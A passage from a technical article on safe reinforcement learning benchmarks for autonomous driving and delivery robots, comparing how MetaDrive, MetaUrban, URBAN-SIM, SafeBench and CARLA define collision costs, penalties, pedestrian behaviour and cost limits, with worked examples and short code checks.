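else if it has hit a vehicle:         cost = crash_vehicle_cost
else if it has hit an object:         cost = crash_object_cost
```

The code stops at the first true condition, so a car that hits a cone and another vehicle on the same step incurs a cost of 1, not 2. With the default values, this works like Safety Gym's indicator cost.

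The order of the checks matters when the costs differ. Suppose a researcher sets the cost of hitting a vehicle to 10 and leaves the others at 1. A car that hits another vehicle and leaves the road on the same step incurs a cost of only 1, because the code checks for leaving the road first. To add the costs or use the largest, the researcher would have to rewrite the function. The simulator also returns a separate true-or-false value for each event, so a study can log what happened without changing the cost.

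An example in MetaDrive's documentation places a cone in front of the car, sets the object cost to −5 and checks that the simulator returns −5 after the crash. The minus sign is harmless in this demonstration, but experiments should use a positive cost because a negative one would make a Lagrangian method reward the agent for hitting cones.

Published descriptions of the MetaDrive cost differ. Li and colleagues list collisions with vehicles, obstacles, sidewalks and buildings. The printed code has no separate cost for sidewalks or buildings, but has one for leaving the road. The documentation also lists a cost for hitting people. Two studies that use "the MetaDrive cost" may therefore count different events, so it is safest to check the cost function in the installed version.

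### Driving on after a collision

In MetaDriveEnv, a collision with a vehicle or object ends the episode. In SafeMetaDriveEnv, the car keeps driving and the simulator records a cost. MetaDrive's documentation explains that the developers want to study safety in extremely dangerous environments, and that ending episodes too often would make training too hard. If collisions ended the episode on a road with 27 obstacles, an untrained agent would keep hitting one of the first few and get very little practice on the rest of the route.

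The episode cost in SafeMetaDriveEnv depends on how long contact lasts. Li and colleagues describe the cost as 1 per time step, so a car that scrapes along a barrier for 50 steps (five seconds) has an episode cost of 50. A car that drives off the road incurs a cost of 1 and the episode ends. The scrape hardly seems 50 times worse than leaving the road. The reward partly makes up for this, since a car that leaves the road early also loses the reward for the rest of the route.

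The default car has no reverse gear, so if it drives straight into a broken-down vehicle, it may stay in contact with it until time runs out, unless it can push the vehicle away or steer past it. A few such episodes could account for most of an average cost.

The time limit has changed between versions. Sample output in the documentation shows no step limit for MetaDriveEnv in version 0.4.1.2 and a limit of 1,000 steps in version 0.4.3. A study should set the limit explicitly, because without one a stuck car can accumulate cost indefinitely.

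### Crash penalties in the reward

The −5 reward for a crash is a problem when comparing constrained and unconstrained methods. In principle, only the cost carries information about safety, and only constrained methods use it. Here, a crash also reduces the reward, so unconstrained methods receive a safety signal too.

If SafeMetaDriveEnv uses MetaDriveEnv's default penalties, a car travelling at 36 km/h normally earns 1.045 per step but gets −5 on a step with a crash, so each crash step reduces its return by 6.045. Ordinary PPO therefore already trains the agent to avoid crashes, as a fixed-penalty method with a weight of about 6 would, although researchers would probably list it as unconstrained in a results table.

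PPO-Lagrangian adds its own weight λ, which makes the total about 6 + λ. Since λ can't be negative, the method can't reduce the total below 6, even if the cost limit would allow a few more crashes. If the built-in penalty is already enough to keep the cost under the limit, λ falls to 0 and the two methods become almost the same. A researcher might then conclude that the constraint has no benefit, when it wasn't needed in the first place.

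The penalty also distorts the returns. Suppose both agents complete the 300-metre route at 36 km/h, but the PPO agent has 20 crash steps and the PPO-Lagrangian agent has 5. For simplicity, assume the crashes don't slow either car.

| Method | Episode cost | Return with the −5 penalty | Return if crashes leave the reward unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20 | 201.6 | 322.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 292.2 | 322.5 |

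Both cars made the same progress. With the penalty, the constrained method appears safer, and it also appears to earn 45% more return, but only because the penalty counts the crashes a second time. A constrained method could drive a shorter distance than the other method and still have the higher return.

SafeMetaDriveEnv has its own configuration, which can override MetaDriveEnv's values, so its crash penalties should be checked directly. According to MetaDrive's configuration page, every environment class has a `default_config()` function that returns its defaults, and `env.config` holds the values in use after a user's changes. The relevant entries are `crash_vehicle_penalty` and `crash_object_penalty`, but the costs and the settings that end an episode are also worth printing. A final check is to drive the car into a cone and print the reward and cost on that step.

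Setting the penalties to 0 removes most of the problem, but the code still replaces the normal reward, so a crash step earns 0 instead of 1.045. To separate reward and cost completely, the researcher has to override the reward function so that the car keeps its normal reward during a crash. MetaDrive's documentation explains how to do this.

Researchers who keep the penalties, for example to match earlier results, should use the same values for every method, describe the baseline as having a crash penalty, and report how far the cars got as well as their return.

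### The nine offline tasks

The agents described so far learn by driving in the simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns only from recorded data, so its mistakes during training cannot cause crashes. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents DSRL, a collection that includes nine MetaDrive tasks.

The tasks combine three road difficulties (easy, medium and hard) with three traffic densities (sparse, mean and dense). For example, SafeMetaDrive-mediumdense-v0 has medium roads and dense traffic. These labels don't specify a map or a density value, so anyone rebuilding a task should copy its configuration from the DSRL package.

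Each task comes with 1,000 recorded drives of up to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues varied the aggressiveness of a rule-based driver to record a range of behaviour. Across DSRL, they also removed recordings that were too similar to others in return and cost. The learning algorithm therefore gets examples of both careful and reckless driving, from which it must learn to earn a high return within the cost limit. After training, the agent drives in the simulator to get its score.

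The cost in these DSRL tasks covers collisions, leaving the road and speeding, so a car can exceed its cost limit just by speeding on an empty road. MetaDrive's default cost doesn't include speeding, so DSRL scores aren't comparable with scores from the standard SafeMetaDriveEnv, despite the environments' similar names.

Liu and colleagues tested each method at cost limits of 10, 20 and 40. The highest episode cost in the recordings is 85 on the easy and hard roads but 50 on the medium roads. On the medium roads, a limit of 40 therefore rules out only the highest-cost recorded episodes.

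Researchers still use the nine tasks, but not always with the same cost limits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at 5, so a policy with an average episode cost of 8 would fail there even though it meets every limit in the original study.

### Replaying recorded traffic

MetaDrive can also reconstruct scenes from real roads. ScenarioNet converts driving data from Waymo, nuPlan, nuScenes, Argoverse and other collections into a single format. MetaDrive then loads the recorded map and vehicles, and the agent replaces the car that made the recording. These roads are more realistic than those built from blocks. Training on them may also be necessary for agents meant to handle real roads, since Li and colleagues found that training on more generated maps did not improve driving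 in Waymo scenes.

In the simplest mode, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths exactly. This works as long as the agent drives much like the original driver. If the agent brakes where the original driver kept going, the car behind keeps following its recorded path and hits the agent. MetaDrive's documentation shows an example and calls such collisions unreasonable.

This lack of realism is a serious problem for safe reinforcement learning. The cost function doesn't check who caused a collision, so the agent incurs a cost even when it is hit from behind. A constrained agent that slows down to be careful may end up with a higher cost than one that keeps pace with the recording, so training could teach it not to brake.

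The `reactive_traffic` setting avoids this. The vehicles start in their recorded positions, but a rule-based driver then controls them and can stop for the agent. The traffic therefore departs from the recording after the first moment, which is acceptable in a study of collisions. Studies that use ScenarioNet data should report which mode they used, because the same policy's costs could differ greatly between modes.

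ScenarioEnv, the environment for recorded scenes, also rewards the car differently, giving 5 for arriving instead of 10 and −1 for a crash instead of −5. It also penalises the car for straying from the recorded path, pointing in the wrong direction or steering sharply at speed. By default, it raises any negative total from these terms to 0, but the printed code applies the crash penalty afterwards, so crashes still reduce the return.

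ScenarioEnv also counts the car as off the road when it is more than 4 metres from the recorded path. Generated roads in MetaDrive have lanes 3.5 metres wide by default. On a real road with lanes of that width, an agent that moved two lanes over to avoid a stopped vehicle would count as off the road, even if it stayed on the tarmac.

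## Tasks with pedestrians

Neither Safety Gym's yard nor the roads that MetaDrive generates have people in them. Simulators that include people mostly put them on pavements or at crossings. Unlike a stationary traffic cone, a pedestrian may stop for the car, keep walking or run out in front of it. An agent's episode cost therefore depends on both how the simulator moves people and how well the agent drives.

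### How simulators move people

In the simplest approach, a scripted pedestrian waits at a fixed spot until the car comes within a set distance, then crosses at a set speed. For example, *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) uses a scene in CARLA, an open-source city driving simulator, in which a person steps out from behind a van as the car nears a zebra crossing.

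Scripted pedestrians ignore the car, so the car alone must avoid a collision, and the difficulty depends on when they step out. A car travelling at 36 km/h that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If a person steps out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if it has already slowed down for the van. It is worth testing whether an agent learns this caution, but if the person always appears in the same place, the agent can memorise the place instead.

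Random pedestrian movement makes it harder for an agent to memorise a task. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) randomly gives the pedestrian a speed of 0, 1 or 2 m/s, so the agent can't rely on the pedestrian having left the car's lane by a particular moment.

Another approach is to replay a real person's recorded path. The pace and hesitations are realistic, but the person was reacting to the traffic at the time. Avoiding them can be harder, because they may walk into a car that wasn't there originally, or easier, if they waited at the kerb for a car that the agent has now replaced.

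A collision-avoidance rule calculates each person's movement from the positions and speeds of everyone nearby. For each pair on course to collide, a common rule called ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance) finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent the collision, and assigns half of that change to each. Each person then moves at the velocity closest to their preferred one that meets all of these requirements. If the rule includes the car, pedestrians help avoid collisions with it, which makes the agent's task easier. Pedestrians can react to the car only if the rule runs during the episode. Some simulators instead run it beforehand and replay the saved paths.

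In the last approach, the pedestrian has its own learned policy, and its behaviour depends on its reward. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), a pedestrian in CARLA loses 120 points of reward if a vehicle hits it, 3 for coming within 3 metres of a vehicle, and 0.02 for every 0.1 seconds that pass. A near miss is penalised as much as 15 seconds of waiting, so the pedestrian has a strong incentive to wait for a gap. Running adds a further penalty, but walking and standing still do not.

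A pedestrian like this may be too easy to avoid, since the agent can learn that people get out of its way. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) trains a pedestrian and a driver together, and the driver loses 30 from its reward if it enters the area around a zebra crossing without yielding to someone near the crossing. Its reward for arriving falls by 0.5 per unit of time, so refusing to yield increases its total reward only if it saves more than 60 units of time.

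*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) uses a learned policy to move pedestrians in CARLA and produce risky encounters. A fair comparison must use the same saved pedestrian policy for every method, because if the policy keeps learning, methods trained later have a different task from those trained earlier. A saved policy may still behave strangely around an agent that drives unlike the vehicles the policy was trained with.

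### A pedestrian who walks into a stopped car

This example uses invented numbers. In a recording, a person leaves the kerb at time 0 and crosses the road at 1 m/s. After 3.5 seconds they reach the strip of road that the agent's car will occupy. The car is 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, so the person needs 2 seconds to cross the strip.

At time 0, the agent's car is 19 metres from the pedestrian's path and travelling at 36 km/h. It takes 1 second to react and 2 seconds to brake, covering 20 metres in total. It stops with its bumper 1 metre past the near edge of the path, while the pedestrian is still half a metre from the car's side.

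A replayed pedestrian can walk through a stationary car because the simulator takes the pedestrian's position from the recording, whereas a reactive pedestrian would stop or walk around the front of the car. If the contact lasts 2 seconds, with steps of 0.1 seconds and a cost of 1 per step of contact, the episode cost is about 20.

If the car had not braked, it would have cleared the line after 2.35 seconds, with the person still 1.15 metres from its path. In the last two rows of the table, the car starts 35 metres away instead. Braking then stops it 15 metres short of the line, but if it keeps going, it reaches the line at the same moment as the person.

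| Car at time 0 | What it does | Cost with a replayed pedestrian | Cost with a reactive pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 metres away | Brakes, stops on the line | 20 | 0 |
| 19 metres away | Keeps going | 0 | 0 |
| 35 metres away | Brakes, stops short | 0 | 0 |
| 35 metres away | Keeps going | 5 | 0, if the person waits |

A car that stands still while the replayed pedestrian walks into it receives four times as much cost as one that hits the pedestrian at 36 km/h, because the fast collision is over in half a second. Training could therefore discourage braking, as with replayed vehicles.

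The reactive pedestrian removes the false cost, but all four rows now cost 0, so the agent has no reason to brake in any of them. An agent that has learned to drive on without braking can have the same cost as a careful one. It therefore helps to test a trained policy with both kinds of pedestrian and to log the car's speed at each contact, which separates people the car hit from people who walked into it. Near misses are also worth recording, even if they don't count towards the cost.

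### MetaUrban's pavements and tasks

*MetaUrban* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) simulates pavements and plazas for small vehicles such as delivery robots, electric wheelchairs and mobility scooters. Its road vehicles come from MetaDrive. In the main benchmark, the agent controls a wheeled delivery robot by steering and by accelerating or braking.

MetaUrban first connects street blocks, such as straights, intersections and roundabouts. It then divides each pavement into up to four zones: one beside the buildings, one for shopfronts, a clear one for walking and one for street furniture. It has seven pavement templates with different combinations of zones. Finally, it adds objects such as trees, bins and parked bicycles, then people, cyclists and other robots.

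The benchmark has two tasks. In Point Navigation (PointNav), the robot has to reach a destination among stationary objects. Social Navigation (SocialNav) adds pedestrians, other moving agents and some road traffic. An episode is a success if the robot completes 95% of its route within 1,000 steps. The robot senses its surroundings with a lidar that has a range of 50 metres.

Wu and colleagues provide 12,800 training scenes and 1,000 test scenes, all built from six of the seven templates, so the test scenes test whether a policy works in new layouts of a familiar kind. A further 100 "unseen" scenes try the policy on a new kind of pavement, the wide commercial pavement of the seventh template, with new objects and pedestrian paths that designers adjusted by hand. Scenes in the main dataset cover 20,000 square metres on average, with ten moving agents per street block and routes averaging 410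 metres.

MetaUrban plans pedestrians' paths with ORCA and with Push and Rotate, an algorithm that resolves deadlocks when agents block each other. The paper's abstract calls the scenes interactive, but the paper lists as a limitation that rules determine how people and other agents move, whereas real people respond to each other and their surroundings. *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) states that planners like ORCA compute paths in advance, which prevents real-time interaction with the agent in training. A MetaUrban pedestrian will avoid a bin and other pedestrians, but it may still walk into a robot that has stopped to let it pass.

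### What the MetaUrban baselines achieved

SocialNav assigns a cost of 1 for each step on which the robot is in contact with another agent, a vehicle or an object. Wu and colleagues set the cost limit at 1, which allows an average of one step of contact per episode. This is far stricter than the limit of 25 in Safety Gym.

The experiments compared ordinary PPO with two safe methods, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-ET. PPO-ET ends a training episode once its cost exceeds a set value. The table gives the success rate followed by the average cost.

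| Method | PointNav, test | PointNav, unseen | SocialNav, test | SocialNav, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 66%, 0.51 | 49%, 0.78 | 34%, 0.66 | 24%, 0.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60%, 0.41 | 60%, 0.53 | 17%, 0.33 | 8%, 0.50 |
| PPO-ET | 57%, 0.47 | 53%, 0.65 | 5%, 0.26 | 2%, 0.62 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that safe reinforcement learning makes the robot much safer but less effective. Results in the test scenes support this. In SocialNav, PPO-Lagrangian halves both the cost and the success rate. Results in the unseen scenes support the conclusion less well. With pedestrians present, PPO-Lagrangian has almost the same cost as PPO and a third of its success rate, while PPO-ET has a higher cost and a lower success rate than PPO.

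PPO and the safe methods all meet the cost limit in every column, so they can be ranked only by return. If success rate is used in place of return, PPO does best in three of the four columns. The comparison gives little evidence of how well the safe methods handle a limit that PPO would break.

PPO's reward also penalises crashes. It adds 0.5 for each metre of progress and subtracts 1 for a crash, so one step of contact cancels out 2 metres of travel. The crash penalties in MetaDrive's reward create the same problem.

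The amount of training may also have differed. PPO trained in 128 parallel copies of the environment and the safe methods in 50, and in PointNav both trained for 12 hours. If the safe methods completed fewer steps in that time, less training could explain part of their lower success rate. PPO-ET's rule probably reduced its training further, because an agent that often collides with people early in training rarely reaches the rest of the route.

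There is another reason to be careful with the unseen PointNav result, where PPO-Lagrangian appears to beat PPO by 60% to 49%. In a separate check with several seeds, Wu and colleagues found that PPO had an average success rate of 63.8% on the unseen scenes, with a spread of 6 points. This average is well above the 49% in the main table, and using it instead removes PPO-Lagrangian's lead.

The paper also reports a Social Navigation Score, the average of a success measure and a measure of how well the robot keeps out of people's personal space. PPO-ET gets 0.52 on the test scenes despite reaching its destination only 5% of the time, and PPO gets 0.64. A robot that never arrives but always keeps its distance would score 0.5, so the score is hard to interpret without the success rate.

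IQL (Implicit Q-Learning), an offline method that learned from 30,000 recorded steps, reached 36% success in the SocialNav test scenes at a cost of 0.39, better than PPO on both measures. In the unseen scenes, its success rate fell to 27% and its cost rose to 3.05.

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of pedestrians. A policy trained with 10 people per 100 metres succeeded 24% of the time at a cost of 0.51. One trained with 5 people succeeded 16% of the time at a cost of 0.75, so training with fewer people made the robot more likely to hit them. When they tested the first policy among 30 people per 100 metres, its success rate fell to 8%, but its cost rose only to 0.68. They suggest that the policy still tended to avoid people even when the robot could no longer get through.

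### Whether a collision ends a MetaUrban episode

MetaUrban's documentation is inconsistent about whether collisions end an episode. One passage lists crashes with other agents, obstacles and humans among the events that do. According to another passage on the same page, MetaUrban, unlike MetaDrive, does not end episodes after collisions.

In the code printed there, a crash with a person ends the episode only if `crash_human_done` is true. Similar settings control whether crashes with vehicles, objects and buildings end it. Reaching the destination or leaving the road always ends the episode.

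The published results suggest that episodes continued after a contact. If the first contact ended an episode, no episode could have a cost above 1, and IQL could not have averaged 3.05. A study that turns on termination at first contact would report lower costs for the same policy, and no policy could exceed a cost limit of 1.

The time limit also needs checking, because the example in MetaUrban's environment guide uses 300 steps and the paper uses 1,000. The example's training and test seeds are the same as those in MetaDrive's example, so following it does not reproduce the paper's split.

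### Hitting a person may cost nothing

The default cost functions printed in the MetaDrive and MetaUrban documentation have no branch for hitting a person. They therefore never use the `crash_human_cost` setting, although the same pages list it with a default of 1.0, which suggests that hitting a person incurs a cost of 1.

| Environment | Reward for hitting a person | Cost for hitting a person |
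|---|---|---|
| MetaDriveEnv, printed code | Unchanged | 0 |
| ScenarioEnv, MetaDrive's documentation | −1 | Described as "almost the same" as in MetaDriveEnv |
| MetaUrban's static environment, printed code | −1 | 0 |
| SocialNav, MetaUrban paper | −1 | 1 per step |

In MetaDriveEnv, the omission matters only to users who add pedestrians themselves. It could matter more in ScenarioEnv, since recordings of real traffic, such as Waymo's, can include pedestrians. The ScenarioEnv reward function shown on MetaDrive's page checks for hitting a pedestrian, so the simulator can detect the event, but the page does not show the cost function. Researchers who switch on `reactive_traffic` should also check whether pedestrians still follow their recordings.

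MetaUrban's printed cost function belongs to the static environment, while SocialNav uses a dynamic one that may have its own function. The paper describes the SocialNav cost explicitly, so its published figures probably include collisions with people. Still, the paper and the printed code differ in other ways. For example, the paper's PointNav cost includes crashes with buildings, but the printed function has no branch for buildings and has one for leaving the road.

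If the branch is missing from an installed version, the omission makes the score incomplete and also skews training toward hitting people. Suppose a robot has to hit either a bin or a person. Both collisions reduce the reward by the same amount, but only hitting the bin adds to the cost. PPO-Lagrangian will therefore train the robot to hit the person whenever λ is above 0.

A short test shows whether the cost function responds to a person. With `env` as the environment to check:

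```
env.reset()
vehicle_id = next(iter(env.agents))
vehicle = env.agents[vehicle_id]

vehicle.crash_vehicle = False
vehicle.crash_object = False
vehicle.crash_human = True
print(env.cost_function(vehicle_id))
```

The function returns the cost and a dictionary of details. A cost of 1 when the car hits a pedestrian shows that the function has a branch for such collisions, while a cost of 0 means it does not penalize them.

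This only tests the function, so the next step is to drive into a pedestrian in the simulator and print `vehicle.crash_human`, the reward, `info["cost"]` and the termination signal on the first step of contact. If `crash_human` stays false, the simulator may be classifying pedestrians as another type of object or failing to detect the contact.

Users can add the missing branch by overriding the cost function, as the documentation recommends for custom costs. For MetaUrban's static environment, it would look like this:

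```
class HumanCostEnv(SidewalkStaticMetaUrbanEnv):
    def cost_function(self, vehicle_id):
        cost, info = super().cost_function(vehicle_id)
        if self.agents[vehicle_id].crash_human:
            cost = max(cost, self.config["crash_human_cost"])
            info["cost"] = cost
        return cost, info
```

Taking the larger value keeps the cost at 1 when the robot touches a person and an object on the same step. It also works if a researcher later gives people a higher cost than objects. The documentation lists logged values for crashes with vehicles, objects and buildings but not people, so the study should log `crash_human` separately. Results from a corrected environment are not comparable with results from the default one, and a paper should mention the change.

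### URBAN-SIM's reactive pedestrians

URBAN-SIM, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a faster simulator for similar pavement scenes. It uses a version of ORCA that runs on graphics processors and adjusts pedestrians' positions during the episode, according to how close other agents are and how fast they are approaching. The pedestrians can therefore respond to the robot. One graphics processor can run 256 different scenes in parallel, at a total of at least 1,800 frames per second.

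In the NavDynamic task, a robot must avoid moving pedestrians and cyclists, while NavStatic has only stationary obstacles. The table shows results for four types of robot trained with PPO.

| Robot | NavStatic success | NavStatic collisions | NavDynamic success | NavDynamic collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled | 52% | 0.31 | 49% | 0.35 |
| Four-legged | 76% | 0.08 | 77% | 0.13 |
| Legs with wheels | 43% | 0.15 | 31% | 0.19 |
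| Humanoid | 78% | 0.13 | 79% | 0.15 |

Moving people barely change the wheeled robot's success rate, but in MetaUrban's test scenes, PPO's success rate falls from 66% on the static task to 34% on the social task. This difference fits the idea that reactive pedestrians are easier to avoid, but it is weak evidence because the two simulators also differ in their scenes, robots and training.

The benchmark has no constrained baseline. Adding one would require defining a cost and a limit, and the collision figures above would be a starting point for choosing the limit.

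### Pedestrian scenes in CARLA

CARLA has more realistic streets than MetaDrive, and many studies have used it for reinforcement learning. These studies mostly handle safety through the reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties among the most common reward terms. Scores from these fixed-penalty methods don't measure how well an agent can keep to a cost limit.

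*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) provides a set of dangerous CARLA scenes that researchers could adapt for constrained methods. Two of its eight scenarios can involve pedestrians. In Straight Obstacle, a pedestrian or cyclist appears unexpectedly on the road, usually from behind something that blocks the car's view. In Turning Obstacle, the car encounters a pedestrian or cyclist while turning at an intersection. Each scenario has ten routes.

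Xu and colleagues generated the scenes with four algorithms that search for starting positions, paths or other settings likely to cause a crash. They kept only the scenes in which at least two of four trained driving agents crashed. Of the 2,352 scenes that remained, 392 belong to the two scenarios with pedestrians or cyclists.

This selection makes the benchmark efficient, but it also biases comparisons in favor of new methods. The four agents used to select the scenes, which were trained with DDPG, SAC, TD3 and PPO, are also the main baselines. Because the scenes were chosen for these agents' failures, a new method could look safer without being any better. A fair study would have to select scenes with separate agents or test every method on the unfiltered set.

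None of the four baselines is a constrained method, and SafeBench's reward shows why a separate cost would help. The agent earns its forward speed as reward on every step, and a collision subtracts 1. At a speed of 8, in the simulator's units, hitting someone cancels an eighth of one step's speed reward. Going faster than 9 subtracts 10, which is ten times the penalty for a collision.

The agents may also have had trouble detecting pedestrians. The basic input has four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the forward speed, the turning speed and a signal for a vehicle ahead. The description of the bird's-eye view mentions boxes for vehicles and lines for lanes and routes, but not people. With the basic input, the agents crashed in 60% to 83% of the selected scenes. Some of those crashes may be due to limited input rather than careless driving.

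A constrained version of SafeBench would need to move the collision penalty from the reward to a cost, add pedestrians to the input, and use the same termination rule for all methods. If a crash ends the episode, the average cost is the share of episodes with a crash, so a limit of 0.05 allows a crash in one episode in twenty. If the episode continues, longer contacts add more cost, as in SafeMetaDriveEnv.

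*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* has another candidate scene, a crossing with a hidden pedestrian. Its stress test has 10, 25 or 50 pedestrians. In the busiest version, 30% of them cross unexpectedly and 40% are described as running, although their speed of 6 km/h is closer to a brisk walk. The study labels recorded driving with a reward that includes an adaptive safety component, so a researcher would again have to define a separate cost to use the scene with a cost limit.

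Outside CARLA, Bouton and colleagues restrict an agent's actions around a pedestrian without using a cost. The car has to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, where a person may use any of three crossings. Before training, an algorithm calculates the highest achievable probability of never colliding after each possible action in each state. The agent may then choose only actions for which this probability is above a threshold, such as 0.99. If no action qualifies, it takes the safest one.

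The threshold is easier to interpret than a cost limit because it is the probability of avoiding a collision. But the calculation needs a model of how the pedestrian moves, and the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy. The modelled pedestrian never goes faster than 2 m/s, so the guarantee does not cover someone who sprints across the road. The method also divides positions and speeds into a grid, which becomes impractical as the number of pedestrians grows.

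*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Lagrangian method at intersections without traffic lights, then adjusts any action whose predicted cost is too high. The agent's network accepts the states of a varying number of surrounding vehicles. A crossing task needs the same flexibility because the number of people nearby keeps changing, but results with vehicles don't show how the method would handle people who can stop or turn around within a single step.

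## Setting the cost function and the cost limit

With an indicator cost, touching a person for one step adds the same cost as clipping the edge of a hazard for one step. Researchers can replace a simulator's default cost, and they have to choose the limit themselves. Safety Gym supplies costs but no limit, because Ray and colleagues think the system's designer should choose it. The behavior a limit permits depends on how the cost function counts unsafe events and on when episodes end.

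### Cost per step or per event

Let uₜ be 1 if the car is touching an obstacle at step t, and 0 otherwise. The two ways of counting are

per step: cₜ = uₜ

per event: cₜ = uₜ (1 − uₜ₋₁)

The per-event cost is 1 only on the step when contact begins. A car that scrapes along a barrier for 50 steps has an episode cost of 50 under the per-step rule and 1 under the per-event rule.

Counting steps makes sense when harm builds up over time, as it does for a car in a forbidden area. Counting events suits collisions, where most of the harm comes from the impact. But once contact has begun, a per-event cost gives the agent no reason to back away. A car that bounces against a kerb can also register several events in a second, so it helps to ignore new contacts with the same object for about ten steps. The agent's observation should include whether it is already in contact, because otherwise two identical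 observations can lead to different costs.

### Indicator or graded cost

Unlike an indicator, a graded cost depends on how far into the hazard the robot is. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, list several forms, including

linear: cₜ = w max(0, 1 − xₜ/r)

quadratic: cₜ = w max(0, 1 − xₜ/r)²

speed: cₜ = w max(0, vₜ − v_limit)

where xₜ is the distance from the centre of the hazard, r is its radius, vₜ is the speed and w is a scaling factor. CRAX uses the linear form for its navigation hazards and the quadratic one for a walking task, where it also adds a one-off cost for falling over.

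The table compares two routes across a hazard with a radius of 0.3 metres, at 0.02 metres per step and with w = 1. One route goes through the centre, and the other passes 0.24 metres from the centre at its closest point.

| Route | Indicator | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the centre | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Clipping the edge | 18 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

A graded cost makes learning easier because moving slightly outwards immediately reduces the cost. With the indicator, the agent has to learn by trial that a shorter crossing incurs less cost. But a graded cost, such as the one Safety-Gymnasium uses when the indicator is switched off, needs a new limit. Under a limit of 25, the car can clip a hazard's edge once per episode with the indicator, ten times with the linear cost and 67 times with the quadratic cost.

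### One limit or one for each danger

Instead of putting one limit on a combined cost, researchers can set a limit for each danger k:

J_Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for k = 1, …, K

A Lagrangian method then needs a multiplier λₖ for each cost. It trains the policy on reward minus Σ λₖcₜ,ₖ and updates each multiplier using the corresponding cost and limit.

With a single limit on total cost, the agent can use the whole limit on whichever danger it gains the most reward by ignoring. If people stand on the shortest route and hazards don't, it can use the whole limit on hitting people. Separate limits prevent this. For example, a study could allow 25 steps in hazards per episode but only 0.01 collisions with people.

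But limits on rare events are hard to train against. Ray and colleagues updated their Car agents after every 30 episodes (30,000 steps). An agent that hits someone in exactly 1% of episodes would have no collisions in 74% of these batches, so its multiplier would usually fall. A batch with one collision would have an average cost of 0.033 per episode, more than three times the limit of 0.01, and the multiplier would jump. Averaging the cost over many batches before each update reduces this noise but makes the multiplier respond more slowly.

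### Severity weights and the CARLA leaderboard

A study that keeps a single limit can still give worse events a higher cost:

cₜ = Σₖ wₖ eₜ,ₖ

where eₜ,ₖ is 1 if an event of kind k begins at step t, and wₖ is its weight. This requires an exchange rate between dangers. With weights of 100 for hitting a person and 1 for entering a hazard, a limit of 25 allows a car that avoids everything else to hit someone in one episode out of four.

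The CARLA leaderboard, a public ranking of driving agents in the CARLA simulator, has a well-known set of weights. An agent's driving score on a route is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by an infraction penalty P between 0 and 1. In the current version, described in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is

P = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type. The older rule in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* started from 1 and multiplied by a fixed factor for each infraction. In the new version a higher number is worse, and in the old version a lower number is worse.

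| Infraction | Coefficient in 2.1 | Score for a full route with one | Multiplier in 2.0 | Score for a full route with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 | 50 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.70 | 58.8 | 0.60 | 60 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.60 | 62.5 | 0.65 | 65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 71.4 | 0.70 | 70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 71.4 | 0.70 | 70 |
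| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 80 | 0.80 | 80 |

Getting stuck in a scenario until it times out carries the same penalty as running a red light, and driving too slowly for the traffic carries up to that penalty. The two versions give almost the same score after a single infraction but differ once infractions accumulate.

Suppose a car hits one vehicle in each fifth of its route. Under the old rule, it scores 14.4 if it stops after two fifths and 7.8 if it completes the route, so stopping early scores higher. Under the new rule, the scores are 16.7 and 22.2. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) cites this incentive as background to the change and reports a best score of only 6.8 out of 100 under version 2.0. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) tested a revised score on agents that stopped after one kilometre,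 and their results fell sharply, as intended. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports a normalised score on long routes for the same reason.

Both versions are still in use. *Safety2Drive* (2025) uses the new coefficients, while *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the old multipliers. A driving score is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names the version. The sample output on CARLA's pages shows a penalty of 0.8 for one red light, which matches neither version.

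Researchers could use the 2.1 coefficients as weights in a constrained task, but they are mild for that purpose. A limit of 0.25 per route would allow one missed stop sign on every route, or one pedestrian hit on every fourth. On the leaderboard, a car that finishes its route after hitting a pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that drives faultlessly but stops halfway. The CARLA team bases the coefficients on severity but does not explain how it chose the numbers.

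### Two cars under four cost functions

The choice of cost function can determine which of two policies counts as safer. In this invented example, Car A and Car B each drive a typical episode under a different policy. Car A crosses the middle of a small hazard in ten steps, hits a cone and stays in contact for four steps, and hits a pedestrian and stays in contact for two. Car B clips the edges of four hazards, spending ten steps in each, and hits nothing.

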